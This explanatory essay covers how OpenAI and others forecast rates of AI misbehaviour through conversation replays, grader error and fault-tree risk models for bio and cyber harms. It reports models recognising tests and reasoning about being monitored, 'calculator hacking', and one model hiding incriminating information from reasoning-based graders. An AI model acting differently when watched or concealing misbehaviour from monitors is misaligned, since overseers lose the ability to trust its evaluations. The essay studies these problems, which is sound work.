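The second set was blind to the outcome, but a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set, which did not significantly beat either rival. One copying error accounts for the entire move from 0.20 back to 0.66. GPT-5.2's rate of untrue facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look much worse than it was. The team published all three versions and warns that the final result against the Challenging Prompts doesn't count as confirmation.

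### Changed conversations or an unrealistic replay

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took GPT-5.4's real conversations after release and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again in the test environment. The total error then splits into two factors:

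measured rate / forecast = (measured rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations)

The first factor compares results for the same model and conversations, so any difference comes from the test environment. The second compares results for the same model and environment, so any difference comes from the conversations. If the forecast is 10, the replay of new conversations gives 12 and the measured rate is 30, the environment accounts for a factor of 2.5 (30/12) and the conversations for a factor of 1.2 (12/10). The two can also partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

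The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, and say they have since fixed this. Correcting such a fault is probably easier than predicting what people will ask next year. But this breakdown of the error covers only one release, and a developer can calculate it only after the release. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would cope with a sudden jump in what a model can do.

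Conversations also change while a model stays the same. For a typical fault, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions then. The researchers had sampled old conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

Replaying the work of AI agents is harder, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read or change files and websites. Connecting an unreleased model to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested the simulation on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees. A judge model was given a real record and a simulated one and had to identify the real one. At first, it picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. This rose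 to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### Tests that models recognise

Challenging Prompts are a biased sample by design, because they are all cases that went wrong before. Many other tests have a further bias, because a model can identify them as tests. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations.

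The detector seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The reasoning GPT-5.2 writes before answering showed a similar pattern. It included comments about the model being graded or monitored in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of the tests designed to reveal deception or cheating.

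A test that a model recognises can mislead unless the model behaves the same way regardless. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced results. The bias could run in either direction. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a news report on later OpenAI research, models that reasoned more about their oversight heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so the tests would have made them look worse than they were.

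Replays were less convincing with a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the comparison with them is rough. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which picked Astra's simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time. That is fairly close to 50%, but developers will have to keep making replays more realistic as models get better at spotting tests.

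### Rare faults and false alarms

A replay can find only the faults that occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Close to the limit, forecasts depend on a handful of replies. If the GPT-5.4 forecasts used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, the figure for calculator hacking came from about three replies. (Chance alone still can't explain that error, since three replies are compatible with a rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000.)

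The limit is higher for faults that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that this rules out new faults that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations, assuming that at most ten such faults exist and that their search never misses a fault that occurs ten or more times in the sample. They have little evidence for the second assumption. The search did find calculator hacking in replays for GPT-5.1, but that fault was common and the researchers already knew about it.

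The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, an approach similar to the methods for extrapolating to rarer events. OpenAI has since announced a tool called LASER that uses simple classifiers to select the conversations most worth grading.

A larger sample doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader marks 200,000 replies, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000.

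| True rate per 100,000 | Bad replies caught | False alarms | Reported rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 20 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 180 | 20 | 100 |

When the true rate is 1 per 100,000, more than nine in ten flags are false alarms and the reported rate is about eleven times too high. If the fault became ten times as common, the reported rate would less than double. At 100 per 100,000, the missed cases and the false alarms happen to cancel out. The correction used for antibody tests would work here too, but it requires knowing the false-alarm rate to within a few per million.

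Checking the forecast after release would not reveal this error, because the same grader marks both sets of replies. A forecast of 10.9 would match a measured rate of 10.9 even though both consisted mostly of false alarms. The good forecasts for GPT-5.4 therefore show that replayed and real conversations lead to similar numbers of flags, but not that the flags are correct. To check the flags, people would have to read a sample of the flagged replies, and a much larger sample of the others to find what the grader missed.

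OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but they have produced some false alarms. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate banned text, which do not break its rules. For coding agents, the company rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 4 means an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Every level 4 flag outside artificial tests has so far been a false alarm.

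Graders can also miss more misbehaviour in one model than in another. In the replay of internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance error alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The graders look for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the reduction may therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders missed. Astra also did better in several tests that depend on its actions, so it probably improved, though perhaps by less than half.

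### Checking the results from outside

OpenAI holds the conversations, employs the researchers and used its own GPT-5 Thinking model as the grader. Outsiders can see from the public registration what the team forecast and when, but they can't recount the faults because the conversations are private and OpenAI publishes only totals. OpenAI's summary and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* both stress the faults whose rates changed most, and neither mentions that replay did no better overall than predicting "no change".

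Outsiders can run replays on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

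Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 with the measured rates. The public conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most tied to tools and long tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

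Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share that bias. For 11 of the models, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, which is better evidence against a strong bias. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure what the match means, since both methods may mainly be measuring ordinary faults such as invented facts.

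The evidence that WildChat can substitute for private data comes only from OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models, so it may work less well for other companies. No group outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication, with WildChat or with another company's conversations. Without a full replication, an outside auditor could still keep a copy of the pre-release forecasts and have people or another company's model regrade a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies.

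## Risk models and expert forecasts for events not yet seen

Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with the help of an AI system, so samples of replayed conversations contain no cases from which to estimate the rate. Analysts instead break such an event into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Suppose a disaster requires three things to happen, and an analyst thinks the best guess for each one's probability could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

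| Step | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt in a given year | 10% | 3.3–30% |
| The attempt works | 1% | 0.33–3% |
| The result becomes a disaster | 10% | 3.3–30% |

The three best guesses multiply to 0.01% a year, or one disaster in 10,000 years. Each guess could be off by a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined range is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, either way, which is 1 in 67,000 to 1 in 1,500 a year. If the analyst is too optimistic or too pessimistic about all three, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the range is 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370 a year.

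The average over all these possibilities is higher than the best guess, because the high values are much further above it than the low values are below it. If each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1 in 5,100 when the errors are independent and 1 in 1,300 when they are fully shared.

The steps themselves can also be correlated. Suppose half of the people who try something are skilled and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate at every step is 50%, which seems to give 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%. In fact 36.5% of people pass all three, nearly all of them skilled. The correct calculation uses the chance of each step among those who passed the earlier ones:

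P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%. Experts therefore need to estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, which is harder than judging each step separately.

Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If two independent routes work 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, warn that using a single small probability for such a step understates the risk.

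### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from a first fault, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system.

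The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In March 1979, when American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt by then was about 2.5%.

The longer record is kinder to the study. American power reactors have now run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without a second core melt, and at 1 in 20,000 the chance of at least one melt in that time is about 20%. By the exact method, one event in 4,500 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 800. Half a century of experience therefore can't show that the estimate was wrong, but it can't rule out a risk 25 times as high either. (Operators and regulators also changed a good deal after 1979, so the record doesn't describe one unchanging hazard.)

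The study's main gap was that it considered operators who failed to act but paid little attention to operators who misread the situation and did the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, misleading instrument readings made operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back emergency cooling that was working. A review panel had already concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

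The Space Shuttle's official odds were much less accurate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

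Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. Looking back around the end of the programme, NASA estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and 1 in 90 for the last. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident without a loss would have been 8%.

The managers' figure was based more on confidence than on calculation, and it did not account for warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets before one failed on *Challenger*. Foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing in 2003. Managers took the safe landings as evidence that such damage was tolerable. NASA's later analysis could include these dangers because the agency by then knew how serious they were.

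Reactors and space shuttles have known parts. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can list in advance how a system might fail, and that this assumption fits AI systems poorly because people use them for so many different things.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

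P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only the first of these four quantities. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about 1,000 times the report's.

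| Report's probability | Probability allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They distinguish errors in the theory, in the model built on it, and in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

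If an argument for a moderate probability is flawed, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that every reassurance is worthless because any argument could be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If each has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. However, two arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, just as correlated steps can.

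Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like that. The chance of a flawed argument doesn't make the collider dangerous, and the formula alone doesn't supply a better number. If the catastrophe had only one chance in a million when the argument was flawed, the one-in-a-billion estimate would only double.

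The formula also applies to less exotic risks, such as that of a Shuttle disaster. If there was a 10% chance that the managers' reasoning was wrong, and the risk was 1 in 100 if it was, their estimate of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1 in 1,000. Published estimates for AI-assisted disasters are mostly between 0.1% and a few per cent a year, so allowing for a flaw in the reasoning could plausibly raise or lower them.

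### From biology tests to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), converts the results of capability tests into expected deaths. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates the effect if AI passed two tests and nobody added safeguards. AI would pass the first if a randomised trial showed that it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It would pass the second if experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

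The arrows in the table show the inputs that change if AI passes both tests.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to avoid being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

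Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but the published totals fit better if it is the share who would get through. Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives the expected number of attacks a year. Righetti assumes that 20% of attacks would become epidemics, each killing about 2.5 million people. With the rounded inputs, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% now and 1.4% with AI. Righetti's own figures come from a simulation that draws each input from a range.

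| | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The difference is 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

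Judging by the published ranges, the estimate of expected deaths is most sensitive to the death toll of an epidemic, to which it is proportional and which could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million. The weakest input to the chance of an attack is the number of people who would attempt one, because no trial can measure it. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of graduates and others who would make an attempt, because more of them might think they could succeed. If AI raised ability but not willingness, the rounded inputs would give a yearly chance of about 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

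The 1.0% is also conditional. In Hong and colleagues' trial, mid-2025 models did not raise the share of beginners who completed the core laboratory tasks, let alone by ten percentage points.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

Analysts can also ask experts directly for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

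| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the typical forecast. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions on the same test correctly, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise.

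The risk now isn't necessarily 1.5%. The experts were imagining a future in which AI had passed the test, and they may have assumed that such an AI would also be very useful in a laboratory.

A later survey supports this reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. The median virologist expected 40% of the beginners with AI to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but 5.2% did. Forecasters thus overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, although they had underestimated how well it would do on a written test.

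These 77 forecasters also put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%. A different panel had forecast that the chance would rise to 1.5% if a condition was met, and o3 had met it months before the 77 gave their estimates. The 77 also used a different definition, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

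The 77 forecasters disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so even the middle half of the estimates covered a 200-fold range. The forecasters agreed more closely after seeing the results and one another's answers, but that doesn't prove their estimates became more accurate.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so modellers have some data on the baseline, though attackers and victims both conceal a lot. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing emails to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and asked experts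 how likely each step was to work, assuming the previous one had.

Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, first separately and then again after discussing their reasons. Each had to supply about 50 estimates, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five invented experts for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI.

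In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These errors compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be about 1/37 of the correct value. In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce risk, the reduction may also be partly an artefact. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

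Anterola and colleagues estimated that unrestricted public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. They started from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone means the added damage could range from $14 billion to $136 billion.

The researchers acknowledge that the other inputs are their own assumptions. About 73% of the total comes from phishing and other simple attacks, a share that results from the baseline split they chose. They also left out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If such AI prevented three quarters of the added damage from simple attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

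For more skilled criminal groups, they estimated the chance of success from AISI's simulated company network, which had no active defenders and which Mythos Preview took over in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the estimates for each step of Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, which describes a different attack, would have given about 8%.

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological attacks and decided that the evidence was too sparse for a numerical estimate. Righetti used similar evidence but published an estimate with a very wide range.

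### False precision

Critics object that multiplying guesses makes the result look more reliable than it is. A phrase such as "12,000 expected deaths a year" is easy to repeat, and people rarely quote the range with it. GovAI has published two versions of Righetti's result. Its web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and about 10,000 expected deaths, while the full report gives 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but someone who saw only one version could easily take its figures as exact.

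The objection matters most when a decision depends on a cutoff. Righetti notes that damage of $100 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the report's central estimate is almost exactly that amount. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 added deaths, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per death. A rule based on the central estimate would therefore lead to opposite decisions for two estimates that differ by only about a factor of two.

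The usual reply is that decisions imply numbers even when nobody states them. By the earlier comparison of a precaution's cost with the loss it could prevent, a company that rejects a safeguard costing $100 million a year against a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the safeguard would lower the annual chance of disaster by less than 1 in 10,000. Some companies have written figures into their policies. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the AI company Magic set its threshold for hacking at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack.

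Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but argue that publishing them lets experts find the step on which they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of 100. This is a good reason to publish the estimate for each step, but a weaker reason to publish a single total, because a company can act on a range, or on knowing that a safeguard would be worthwhile across most of that range.

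Scoring forecasts of the total risk would take too long to be of much use. If one forecaster gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and another gives 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance under the first forecast and 86% under the second. It would take about a century without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first forecast by more than three to one. Researchers can score forecasts of the intermediate steps much sooner. For example, Parry and colleagues' panel expects 7% of beginners using AI to complete the core laboratory tasks if researchers repeat the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if they repeat it in 2030.
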